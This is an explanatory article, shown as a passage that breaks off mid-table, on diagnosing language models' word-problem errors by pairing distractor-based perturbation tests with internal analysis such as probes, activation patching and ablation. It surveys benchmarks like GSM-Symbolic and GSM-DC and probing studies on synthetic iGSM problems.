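# Combining perturbation tests with internal analysis of language model reasoning

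## What do perturbation tests and internal analysis each measure?

A perturbation test changes a reasoning problem in a controlled way and records whether a language model still solves it. Internal analysis reads or alters the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers combine the two because a wrong answer alone rarely shows what went wrong.

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes muffins with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make in a day? The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18. This problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced to diagnose how models fail. If we add that five of the eggs are smaller than average, the answer is still 18, because size doesn't affect the price or the count. A model that answers 8 has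 subtracted the five smaller eggs: (16 − 3 − 4 − 5) × 2 = 8.

A distractor is text with no bearing on the answer. A NoOp clause (for "no operation") is a distractor that seems to require a calculation but doesn't. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both wrote out their steps, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

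A perturbation is useful because the tester knows beforehand how it should affect the answer. Adding the clause about small eggs should change nothing, and raising 16 to 20 should give 26. If five eggs had broken on the way to the market, 8 would be correct, so a model that answers 8 has responded to "smaller" as it should have responded to "broken". But 8 is also half of 16, so a careful tester would try the same story with other numbers before concluding that the five caused the error. The test measures how the output depends on the input but doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other.

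### Two ways to arrive at 8

One explanation is that the model treated the clause as relevant, internally representing the five small eggs as eggs that Janet cannot sell, and then calculated correctly. This would be a recognition failure, an error in working out which quantities and relations the problem requires.

The other explanation is that the model represented the clause as irrelevant but still used its number in the calculation. For example, a component that copies numbers towards the answer might copy the five along with the rest. This would be a procedure failure, meaning an error in carrying out a solution whose requirements the model has represented correctly. Arithmetic slips, such as answering 17 after setting up the right sum, are also procedure failures.

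Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They separate abstract formulation (finding the relevant quantities and turning the story into a mathematical expression) from arithmetic computation (evaluating the expression). Researchers can test part of this distinction without access to the model's internals. If a problem says that Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and worked 50 minutes, a model can give the number, 10, or just the expression, 12 × (50/60). A model that gets the expression right but the number wrong has a problem with computation.

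The choice of operations is harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues count it as part of formulation. ACER's guide *Newman's error analysis* describes a 1970s scheme for diagnosing pupils' mistakes that makes it the third of five stages: reading the problem, comprehending it, "transforming" it by working out what maths it needs, processing the numbers and recording the result. *SMART* (2025), a test of language models based on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving, also scores planning separately from understanding the question and doing the arithmetic. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, use the duck problem to illustrate four stages. The solver reduces the story to a schema (a quantity produced, two consumed, the remainder sold at a price), forms the plan (x − y − z) × u, fills in 16, 3, 4 and 2, and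 computes the answer.

The second of those stages produces an operation plan, which is the set and order of operations before the numbers are worked out. Finding "subtract the five" in the plan does not show whether the error is one of recognition or procedure, and the model prints 8 in both cases. The model may have misread the clause and planned faithfully from that reading, which is an error of recognition. Or it may have read the clause correctly and then formed a plan that ignored that reading, which is an error of procedure. The model could also form a correct plan and still print 8, if it wrongly includes the five when it puts the numbers into the plan.

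### The parts of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split depends on the model; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in Qu and Gomes's experiments, has 80 layers. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it.

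Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one: it gives every available position a weight, the weights sum to one, and it adds a weighted mixture of what it found there. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each token separately, with no access to the others. Written as in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, but leaving out a rescaling step before each component, one layer does this:

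- state after attention = old state + sum of the outputs of all heads
- new state = state after attention + MLP output

Attention heads cannot use information from later tokens. If the clause about small eggs comes at the end of the story, the hidden states over "16 eggs" are therefore identical with and without it, and any disruption it causes must begin at its own tokens or after them.

After the last layer, a step called the unembedding compares the final hidden state with every token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score, or logit. The model converts the scores into probabilities. The system uses these to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

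This loop is why the style of answer matters. In direct answering, the model gives its final answer with no written steps. Qu and Gomes get this by telling the model to answer without showing its reasoning, so it has to compute all of (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 in its hidden states. In a chain of thought, the model writes reasoning steps before its final answer. Once it has written "16 − 3 − 4 = 9", later tokens can attend to the 9. A human reader can also check the steps, though they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what produced the answer.

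### Tools that read

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity or property from hidden states. For the duck problem, a researcher could gather many stories in which five eggs break and many in which five are merely small, then record the hidden state at a chosen token and layer for each. The probe would be trained on these hidden states to predict whether the five eggs should be subtracted from the total, and tested on stories outside the training set. Even a high test score can mislead, because the probe may have learned only to detect the word "broke". A powerful probe may also learn to solve the task itself using other information in the hidden state, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on scrambled labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it gives no evidence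 that the model uses that information.

The logit lens applies a model's unembedding step to a middle layer as if it were the last, and lists the tokens closest to the hidden state there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model is completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the hidden state over "Tower". The method needs no training, and its output is easy to read. But later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and a hidden state may carry information the model needs even when no matching word ranks near the top. In some models, the lens lists few plausible tokens, so researchers train a small correction for each layer before applying the lens.

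Direct logit attribution measures how much one component adds to the score of one output token. It exploits the fact that layers add. The final hidden state is the sum of the initial vector and everything that heads and MLPs contributed along the way, so the score for "8" also splits into a sum, with one term per component:

contribution of a component to a token's score = component's output · unembedding vector of that token

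The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Raising every token's score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often compare two tokens, for example by measuring how much a head raises the score of "8" relative to "18". The method counts only what a component writes directly to the output. If a head causes a later MLP to write the wrong answer, "8", the method does not attribute that error to the head.

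### Tools that intervene

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and measures the change in output. It takes three runs. In the source run, the model gets the duck problem with a harmless clause, such as "five of the eggs have speckles", and answers 18. In the target run, it gets the clause about small eggs instead and answers 8. The two clauses must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The third run repeats the target problem, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one saved from the source run. Researchers can patch the output of a single head or MLP in the same way.

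A common way to report the result is the normalised patching effect:

patching effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the log-probability of the same answer, here 18, in one of the three runs. Log-probabilities are negative, and closer to zero means more likely. Suppose 18 has a log-probability of −4.2 in the target run, −0.2 in the source run and −1.2 after patching. Then the effect is (−1.2 + 4.2) / (−0.2 + 4.2) = 3/4 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the patch moved nothing and 1 means that it carried the answer all the way to its level in the source run. (Values outside this range are possible, for instance when a patch makes 18 even less likely.)

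The choice of scale changes the result. Those three log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of about 1.5, 82 and 30 per cent, and the same formula applied to the probabilities gives 0.36. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer measures that follow the scores roughly linearly, because components add to scores, and the same addition can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. A rise in the log-probability of 18 doesn't show whether the patch supported 18 or only suppressed 8. Their first choice is the difference between the two answers' scores, though that can also rise when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's score.

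An intervention shows that changing part of the computation changes the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, but it is still easy to overinterpret. Patching the last layer at the last token gives an effect of 1 by construction, because the model's output is computed directly from that state. A high effect in a late layer shows that the relevant information has reached that layer, but the information may have been computed many layers earlier. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. With the speckled and small eggs, it will find the components that handle the difference between those clauses but miss those that multiply by 2 in both.

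The result of a patch also depends on its direction. The patch above puts states from a successful run into a failing one, which tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Putting states from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the states they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can disagree. If a correct answer needs two heads working together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, and corrupting one leaves it intact.

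An effect measured by patching may change when another part of the model changes. Suppose a patch shows that one head adds 0.5 to the score gap between two answers. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot determine whether the head would still add 0.5 after a change to a head upstream of it. The effect can also stay nearly the same. When they directly tested one well-studied pair of connected heads in the small model GPT-2, changing the first altered the effect of the second by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run, though they regard this result as exploratory.

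Ablation switches off a component to see what the model can no longer do. The researcher sets the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is less disruptive, because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the rest of the model normally receives. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes all the information the component was carrying. It can also understate a component's importance, because other attention heads sometimes compensate for much of the loss.

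Ablation can produce particular kinds of error on demand. Qu and Gomes give a model a problem in which fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so the correct answer for the whole city is 5,572 minutes. When they switch off a random set of heads, the model sets the problem up correctly but makes an arithmetic error and answers 5,570, which is a clear procedure failure. When they switch off a different set, which they had linked to planning, the model works out the time per mile correctly but then states that the whole city also takes 398 minutes. They class this as a failure of operation planning. The written steps do not show whether the model had lost the relation between 3 miles and 42, or still represented it but never turned it into a multiplication.

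## What can changes in accuracy alone reveal about the cause of an error?

A drop in accuracy shows that a change to a problem caused errors, and good controls can narrow down which part of the change caused them, but neither can show what went wrong inside the model. Much of the debate about what such drops mean goes back to a 2023 paper by Shi, Chen and colleagues. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* added single irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K.

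Shi and colleagues started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. In one, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4, so she needs 8 more. They inserted a sentence just before each question and varied its topic, the person it named and the size of its number. "Jeanne's father rides 6 kilometres to the bus station every day" is close to the story in all three respects, while "The shoe size of Jack is 5000" is far from it. They checked by hand that no inserted sentence affected the correct answer, and produced 58,052 problems in total.

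OpenAI's Codex model solved 95 of the 100 original problems with a chain of thought. But with every prompting method tested, at most 18 per cent of the problems it had originally solved were still solved whichever sentence was added. This measure is severe because one failed variant counts against the whole problem. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each variant would solve forty in a row only 13 per cent of the time.

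Shi and colleagues' other results reveal more about the cause. The size of the irrelevant number made little difference, but the extra sentence's overlap with the wording of the problem mattered. When they sampled 20 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for up to 99.7 per cent of problems. So the models could usually produce the right solution, but the extra sentence made them less likely to do so.

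### The pattern-matching claim

Mirzadeh and colleagues, who introduced the NoOp clause, drew a much stronger conclusion. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87 per cent on the originals, 88.6 with new names, 83.1 with new numbers and 79.1 with both.

Adding clauses that do affect the answer lowered the scores further. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The first harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the second also adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10. Across all the templates, Gemma's accuracy fell from 79.1 to 68.1 per cent with one extra clause and to 41.8 with two. GPT-4o's fell less, from 94.9 to 93.9 and then 88.

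NoOp clauses reduced accuracy the most. Compared with GSM8K, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, 32 points for GPT-4o and 65.7 points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn statements into operations, for example by treating "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. They hypothesised that models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". On this view, the models subtract the small kiwis because similar phrases appeared with subtraction in training.

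The drop in accuracy doesn't establish this, though it may be true of some models. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with. Extra clauses add steps, and a model that makes occasional slips will do worse on longer problems however it reasons. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy falls faster as clauses are added, which a constant error rate per step would not produce. But the added steps are also harder, since the discount needs a comparison as well as a multiplication. Word problems seldom mention a quantity for no reason, so a model that assumed the quantity in a NoOp clause mattered, and reasoned soundly from there, would also subtract the five kiwis.

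In one experiment, the prompt for each NoOp problem began with eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Accuracy barely improved for Llama 3 8B, from 18.6 to 19.6 per cent, but it rose from 4.7 to 48.3 per cent for Gemma 2B and from 16.2 to 62.5 per cent for Mistral 7B. Gemma 2B had scored only 8.2 per cent on the templates without NoOp clauses, so it was probably copying the worked procedure. If so, copying can prevent errors on NoOp problems as well as cause them.

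### Which distractors, and which steps?

Later benchmarks tried to learn more from the errors themselves. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a test that represents each problem as a graph of quantities and the links between them. They fix the path from the given numbers to the answer, attach irrelevant quantities elsewhere, and then turn the graph into text. The graph determines which quantities are irrelevant, so nobody has to judge this from the text.

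They also score the written steps. Path accuracy requires the model to use every quantity it needs and no others, even if it gets the sums wrong. Step accuracy requires every equation to be right as well. On five-step problems, raising the number of irrelevant quantities from 1 to 15 cut the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43 to 19 per cent and that of GPT-4.1 from 26 to 2. (These are not rates of correct final answers, which stayed relatively high.)

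The gap between a model's scores for finding the right path and for getting everything right gives a rough idea of where errors arise. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems without distractors and tested it on problems with them, it found the right path 41.3 per cent of the time and got everything right 35.9 per cent of the time. So most of its failures involved the wrong quantities, and arithmetic errors alone caused only about 5 failures per 100 problems. Training with distractors raised the scores to 74.7 and 73.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues infer from the narrower gap that irrelevant text disrupts arithmetic as well as the choice of path. But this compares two differently trained models facing the same distractors. A more direct test would compare how often one model makes arithmetic errors with and without distractors.

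A model that takes a wrong path may also have represented a quantity as irrelevant and still used it in a step, so a wrong path doesn't establish a recognition failure. Scoring formulation and arithmetic separately, as Cheng and colleagues do, doesn't distinguish these two causes either.

*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) sorts distractors by type and tests models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 3,685 altered problems in Bangla. The examples below apply its types to the duck problem. The error rates are ranges across groups of models and include problems the models would have failed even without the distractors.

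| Type of distractor | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of quantity, different owner | A neighbour's ducks lay 12 eggs | 46–94% |
| Another property of the same objects | Each egg weighs 60 grams | 24–81% |
| An event with no net effect | Janet planned to give away 5 eggs but kept them | 27–86% |

Distractors with quantities belonging to someone else were the hardest, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the last two. This fits what Shi and colleagues found about overlap with the original wording. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points. Two Qwen 3 reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, lost 14.2 to 19.9 points. Their longer reasoning didn't remove the problem, even though the distractors lengthened it further. On one set, Qwen 3 8B went from about 2,070 tokens per problem to 3,660.

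Al Nazi and colleagues then trained models to write a graph of the calculation, which a program executes. Their best model, based on Gemma 3 12B, still lost 12 to 14.4 points when they added distractors. Arithmetic slips can't explain that loss, because the program did the arithmetic. The model must have chosen the wrong quantities or operations, or written a graph that wouldn't run.

In these graphs, the model also labels each quantity as relevant or not. At an earlier stage of training, the labels raised the 12B model's accuracy on one set of distractor problems from 60.4 to 65.4 per cent, but barely changed it on the original problems. Labelling may help the model recognise what is irrelevant. It may also let the model record a number without using it, which would fix a procedure failure.

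### How much of the effect remains in 2026?

The effect has nearly vanished for some of the strongest models tested in 2026. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun of the NoOp test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, never released the NoOp problems, so the rerun used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy again fell sharply when all 945 usable clauses were included, but GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

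Some of the rejected clauses could clearly change the answer. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A typical accepted clause was about unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later total.

The GPT-4o result matters most because the rerun used the version that was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published. Progress in newer models therefore can't explain why its loss disappeared, so the choice of clauses must. This doesn't settle how much of the original 32-point loss came from ambiguity, though. The kiwi problem isn't ambiguous in the way the basketball clause is, since small kiwis are still kiwis. The selection may also be circular, because a language model picked the clauses and may have kept those that are easy for language models to dismiss. A second model used as the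 checker kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, and the two often disagreed about which to keep, but the losses were negligible with either model's selection.

The argument about ambiguity does not apply to logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a distractor as a rule that shares terms with the puzzle but does not change the status of any possible conclusion. It tested models on 576 puzzles at each level of distraction.

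| Model | Accuracy with no distractors | Accuracy with 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7% | 50.4% |

With 20 distractors added, Gemini 3.1 Pro made five more errors on 576 puzzles. GPT-5.4 made ten more with reasoning on, but its accuracy fell by over 13 percentage points with reasoning off. So the effect has shrunk to almost nothing in the best reasoning models but remains large in weaker models and in at least one strong model when it answers without extended reasoning.

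Resistance to one perturbation doesn't guarantee resistance to another. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on competition maths problems rewritten or reformatted in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3 per cent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which had coped with the vetted NoOp clauses, lost 52 per cent.

### Controls and what they rule out

Several of these disputes turn on whether a test had the right controls.

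The most basic requirement is that the correct answer stays the same. Otherwise, a model marked wrong may have correctly solved a different problem. Zheng and colleagues can guarantee this by logic. With stories, testers could give the altered problem to several people and check whether they all reach the original answer. It also helps to include similar clauses that do change the answer, such as five eggs breaking on the way to market. Without them, a model that skipped every late clause would get a perfect score.

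A control sentence of the same length tests whether any extra text would have lowered accuracy as much. The sentence about small eggs suggests subtraction, but it also makes the duck problem longer and may separate the numbers from the question. If an equally long sentence about the weather lowers accuracy just as much, the suggestion of subtraction isn't the cause.

Pairing means comparing each problem with its own altered version, so that a difference in difficulty between two sets of problems isn't mistaken for an effect of the change. Pairing also affects the statistical analysis, because fifty versions of one template aren't fifty independent problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on GSM-Symbolic's changed names and numbers, allowing each template to have its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 models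 showed a significant change in accuracy.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant differences for nearly all their models. But they treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact in their test, although a sample that small leaves it uncertain by several points. They acknowledge that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. This criticism doesn't affect the NoOp results, which Długosz and colleagues didn't retest.

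Matching the digits rules out harder arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues measure the numerical load of a problem by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers written in it as digits:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the duck problem's 16, 3, 4 and 2, γ is about 2.6. Multiplying each number by ten raises γ to 6.6 without changing the reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep their numbers close to GSM8K's, but Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers were larger, and that the difference accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. In a distractor test, the filler should sometimes contain a number too ("five of the eggs have speckles"). This separates the effect of an extra number from the effect of a hint to subtract it.

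Długosz and colleagues also tried four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two asking for Python code. For five of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant under any of them. The prompts that still produced a significant drop differed among the other three models, so similar drops may well have had different causes in different models.

### Testing a single operation

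Word problems can mix reading, planning and arithmetic, so one option is to test a simpler task. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests whether models can count the items in a list. Each list had clear separators, no duplicates and no distractors, and contained only one kind of item: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. A reliable counting procedure should be equally accurate on all six.

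None of the four models did. The gap between the best and worst kinds was about 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2, so the headline figure of over 40 points applies only to o3.

Ríos-García and colleagues then tried to rule out other causes. When they matched the lists by number of tokens, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points, and the gaps widened for all the models except o3, whose gap hardly changed. Telling the models what the separator was made little difference. More reasoning effort tended to widen o3's gap. They also tested whether the models could tell where one item ends and the next begins, by asking them to copy out each list with tags around every item. Most models did this better than they counted, which suggests that the errors come from adding up the items.

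But o3, which had the largest gap, was no better at tagging than at counting. The stronger evidence for o3 is that its gap stayed at 41 points when the items were already tagged. For DeepSeek-V3, providing the tags cut the gap from 14 points to 2.5, so finding the items may have been much of its problem.

This design isolates a single operation about as well as any behavioural test has so far. It removes relevance judgements and multi-step planning, so neither can explain the accuracy gaps between kinds of item. But it doesn't fully separate counting from the other skills the task requires. For instance, access to a Python tool raised accuracy but also widened the gaps. The models may have chosen when to use the tool differently for different items, or they may have miscopied some kinds of item into the code.

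### Different faults with the same answers

Suppose a tester applies all these controls to the duck problem. The model answers 18 both when five eggs have speckles and when the extra sentence is about the weather. It answers 8 when five eggs are small and 6 when six are small. The tester can conclude that the model subtracts the number of small eggs, and that neither length nor harder arithmetic caused the errors.

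But these answers fit a recognition failure and a procedure failure equally well. Asking "Can Janet sell the small eggs?" may not distinguish them. The model might answer yes in either case, because a direct question starts a new computation, in which it may read the clause correctly even if it misread it before. To tell the two failures apart, we would need to know how the model represented the eggs in the run that produced 8, which the answer alone doesn't show.

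## Can a model's intermediate quantities be read from its hidden states?

One way to find out how a model represents intermediate quantities is to train probes on its hidden states. In small models, probes have recovered them with over 95 per cent accuracy, and the probes' mistakes often coincide with the models' own. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on synthetic word problems and probed them for six properties, including whether the answer requires a given quantity.

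### Problems built from a graph

Ye and colleagues trained their models from scratch because public models learn from web text that may contain GSM8K problems or close copies, so a correct answer may come from memory. GSM8K's own training set has only about 7,500 problems, too few to train a new model, so they wrote a program that generates unlimited problems and called the resulting data iGSM.

The program first chooses a hierarchy of items, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks, and decides which contain which. It then builds a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends on the first. A stated quantity can depend on up to four others, one of which may be a random number. The program starts with the part of the graph that leads to the answer, which has an exact number of arithmetic operations, and then adds quantities that the answer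 doesn't need. Finally, it writes one sentence for each stated quantity and shuffles the sentences.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, 17 + 13 = 30 becomes 7. No result exceeds 22, so few errors come from difficult sums, and most must come from choosing or ordering the steps.

In plainer words and a more helpful order, their easy example runs:

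- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- Central High's number of film studios is the sum of those two numbers.
- The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than its messenger backpacks plus Central High's film studios.
- Riverview High's number of film studios is 5 times the sum of the backpacks in each film studio and the school daypacks in each dance studio.
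- Riverview High's number of dance studios is the sum of four things: the backpacks, messenger backpacks and school daypacks in each film studio, and all of Central High's backpacks.
- How many backpacks does Central High have?

The solution takes four calculations:

- Central High's film studios: 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7
- School daypacks in each film studio: 12 + 13 + 7 = 32, which becomes 9
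- Backpacks in each film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
- Central High's backpacks: 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16

No sentence gives the number of backpacks in a film studio, so the solver has to know that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks and add them up. The two sentences about Riverview High are distractors. Apart from the school's name, they mention only things that also appear in the rest of the problem, and one of them depends on the answer.

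The main model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with a newer way of encoding word order. It was trained on chains of thought containing only the quantities the answer required. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, it solved 99.5 per cent of new 21-operation problems and 84.3 per cent of those with 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The model can't have succeeded by memorising templates, because the test problems used solution templates that never appeared in training.

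The models also wrote almost no unnecessary steps on ordinary test problems. A model that decided which quantities were relevant as it wrote would sometimes compute an unnecessary one, such as the number of film studios at Riverview High. Ye and colleagues therefore infer that the models identify the necessary quantities before they start writing.

### Six probes

To test this, they trained probes for six properties. The examples below come from the easy problem, just after the model has written that each film studio has 22 backpacks.

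| Property | What the probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Whether the answer requires quantity A | Yes for Central High's film studios, no for Riverview High's |
| Depends on | Whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | Central High's backpacks depend on the 17 daypacks |
| Known | Whether the written solution already includes A | Yes for the daypacks in each film studio |
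| Value | A's value from 0 to 22, or a separate label if it isn't known yet | 9 for those daypacks |
| Computable next | Whether the solution already includes everything A depends on | Yes for Central High's backpacks and for Riverview High's film studios |
| Necessary and computable next | Whether both are true | Of those two, only Central High's backpacks |

The first two probes look at the model before it writes anything, and the other four look at the start of the solution or the end of a written sentence. (Other researchers have probed for operators and operands, or for whether the final answer will be correct.)

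The quantity to be predicted changes from problem to problem, whereas an ordinary probe always predicts the same property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. To specify the quantity, Ye and colleagues cut the text off at the chosen point, added the quantity's name between two markers, and ran the model on the result. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the closing marker. They froze the model's weights, apart from a small trainable adjustment to the step that turns tokens into vectors. This adjustment could shift the 768-dimensional vectors in only eight independent directions.

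As a control, Ye and colleagues trained the same probes on a transformer with random weights. The probes did much better on the trained model, so most of their success must depend on what the model learned in training rather than on the probes' own training.

The "necessary" probe was 94.7 to 99.9 per cent accurate on ordinary problems, including ones longer than any in training. The "computable next" probe was about 99 per cent accurate. Some of the other scores are inflated because most of the labels are "no". Always guessing "no" would be right 83 per cent of the time for "depends on" and 92 per cent for "necessary and computable next". When Ye and colleagues scored the "yes" and "no" cases separately, the "depends on" probe was still at least 97.9 per cent accurate on both. The "necessary and computable next" probe fell to 86.7 per cent on the "yes" cases in one set of long problems.

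The "depends on" probe was about as accurate for quantities the answer didn't need as for those it did, even before the model had seen the question. Ye and colleagues regard this as a skill beyond what the training solutions required. The result is less surprising when the question comes last, because until then nothing in the text shows which dependencies will matter.

A weakness of this method is that the probe uses a hidden state computed after the quantity is named, so the trained layers may work out the dependency at that point instead of retrieving a result they already had. The random-weights control can't rule this out, because a random model couldn't do that extra work either. The models' written solutions provide separate evidence for the "necessary" property, since they leave out what they don't need. There is no such evidence for dependencies that never appear in a solution.

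The probe results also suggest that the model may find the necessary quantities by tracing the dependency graph backwards from the question over successive layers. In the shallower layers, the "necessary" probe worked best for quantities close to the question, and it was more accurate for distant ones in deeper layers. Depth also affected how well models solved the problems. A 20-layer model solved 87.4 per cent of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer model about twice its size solved 27.3 per cent.

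### Errors shared by the probe and the model

Ye and colleagues then used a perturbation that made the models write unnecessary steps. They generated a problem as usual but asked about a different quantity. This changed which quantities were necessary without changing the facts. On the longest of these problems, correct solutions averaged about 0.4 unnecessary quantities.

Across all quantities in these altered problems, the "necessary" probe was about 90 to 98 per cent accurate, but on the quantities that the model went on to compute needlessly, it was right only about 17 to 49 per cent of the time. The probe usually classified these quantities as necessary before the model had written its first step, so some unnecessary steps are predictable. They look like recognition failures, in which the model misjudged what the problem required, even though it carried out the extra steps correctly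 and its final answers were correct.

These percentages measure how many of the unnecessary steps involved a quantity that the probe had already classified as necessary. Designing a warning system would instead require knowing how often the model computes an unneeded quantity after the probe classifies it as necessary.

In each solution with a wrong answer, Ye and colleagues found the first quantity that the model shouldn't have computed at that point. They then checked what the probes had predicted just before it.

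| Probe | Accuracy on all quantities | Accuracy on the first wrong quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Computable next | 98.5–99.3% | 57–77% |
| Necessary and computable next | 97.7–99.5% | 40–61% |

They conclude that the errors came mainly from the model wrongly representing these quantities as ready to compute. The association is strong, but "mainly" is too strong for the first probe, which correctly classified most of the quantities as not ready even though the model tried to compute them. In those cases, either the probe misread the model's state, or the model represented the quantity correctly and still wrote the wrong step, which would be a procedure failure.

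The other probe's errors are hard to classify because it tests for two properties at once. A model might wrongly represent a quantity as necessary, which would be a failure of recognition. Or it might correctly represent what the answer requires but not what it has already computed, which would be a failure of procedure. Applying the "necessary" probe to the same quantities would help separate the two.

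GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI models available to Ye and colleagues in 2024, also computed unnecessary quantities or tried to compute others too early. But nobody outside OpenAI could access the models' hidden states to check whether those errors had the same cause.

### A shortcut that fails on subtraction

The models in that study wrote out their steps. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied direct answering instead, using a similar 12-layer GPT-2 and the same arithmetic modulo 23. Their problems were bare formulas with no irrelevant information, such as:

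m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, b = ?

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve them one step at a time. After training on problems of up to five steps, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on new problems of that length, 99 per cent on six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent on seven-step ones.

Activation patching gave evidence of the steps themselves. Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two equations, copied hidden states from the changed problem into the original, and measured how far the score of the correct answer fell. Some changes kept d the same, such as replacing "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" with "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10", where d is 15 in both. With these changes, patches from the third step onwards had little effect, but they had a clear effect when the change also altered d. So the hidden states at that point were passing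 on the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it.

They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step took up six tokens, and a model restricted to six tokens could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once it could also attend to the previous step's result.

Training on shuffled equations produced very different behaviour. The model now did well only when no variable was subtracted, as these results for equations in the order of calculation show:

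| Variables subtracted | 3-step problems | 4-step problems | 5-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
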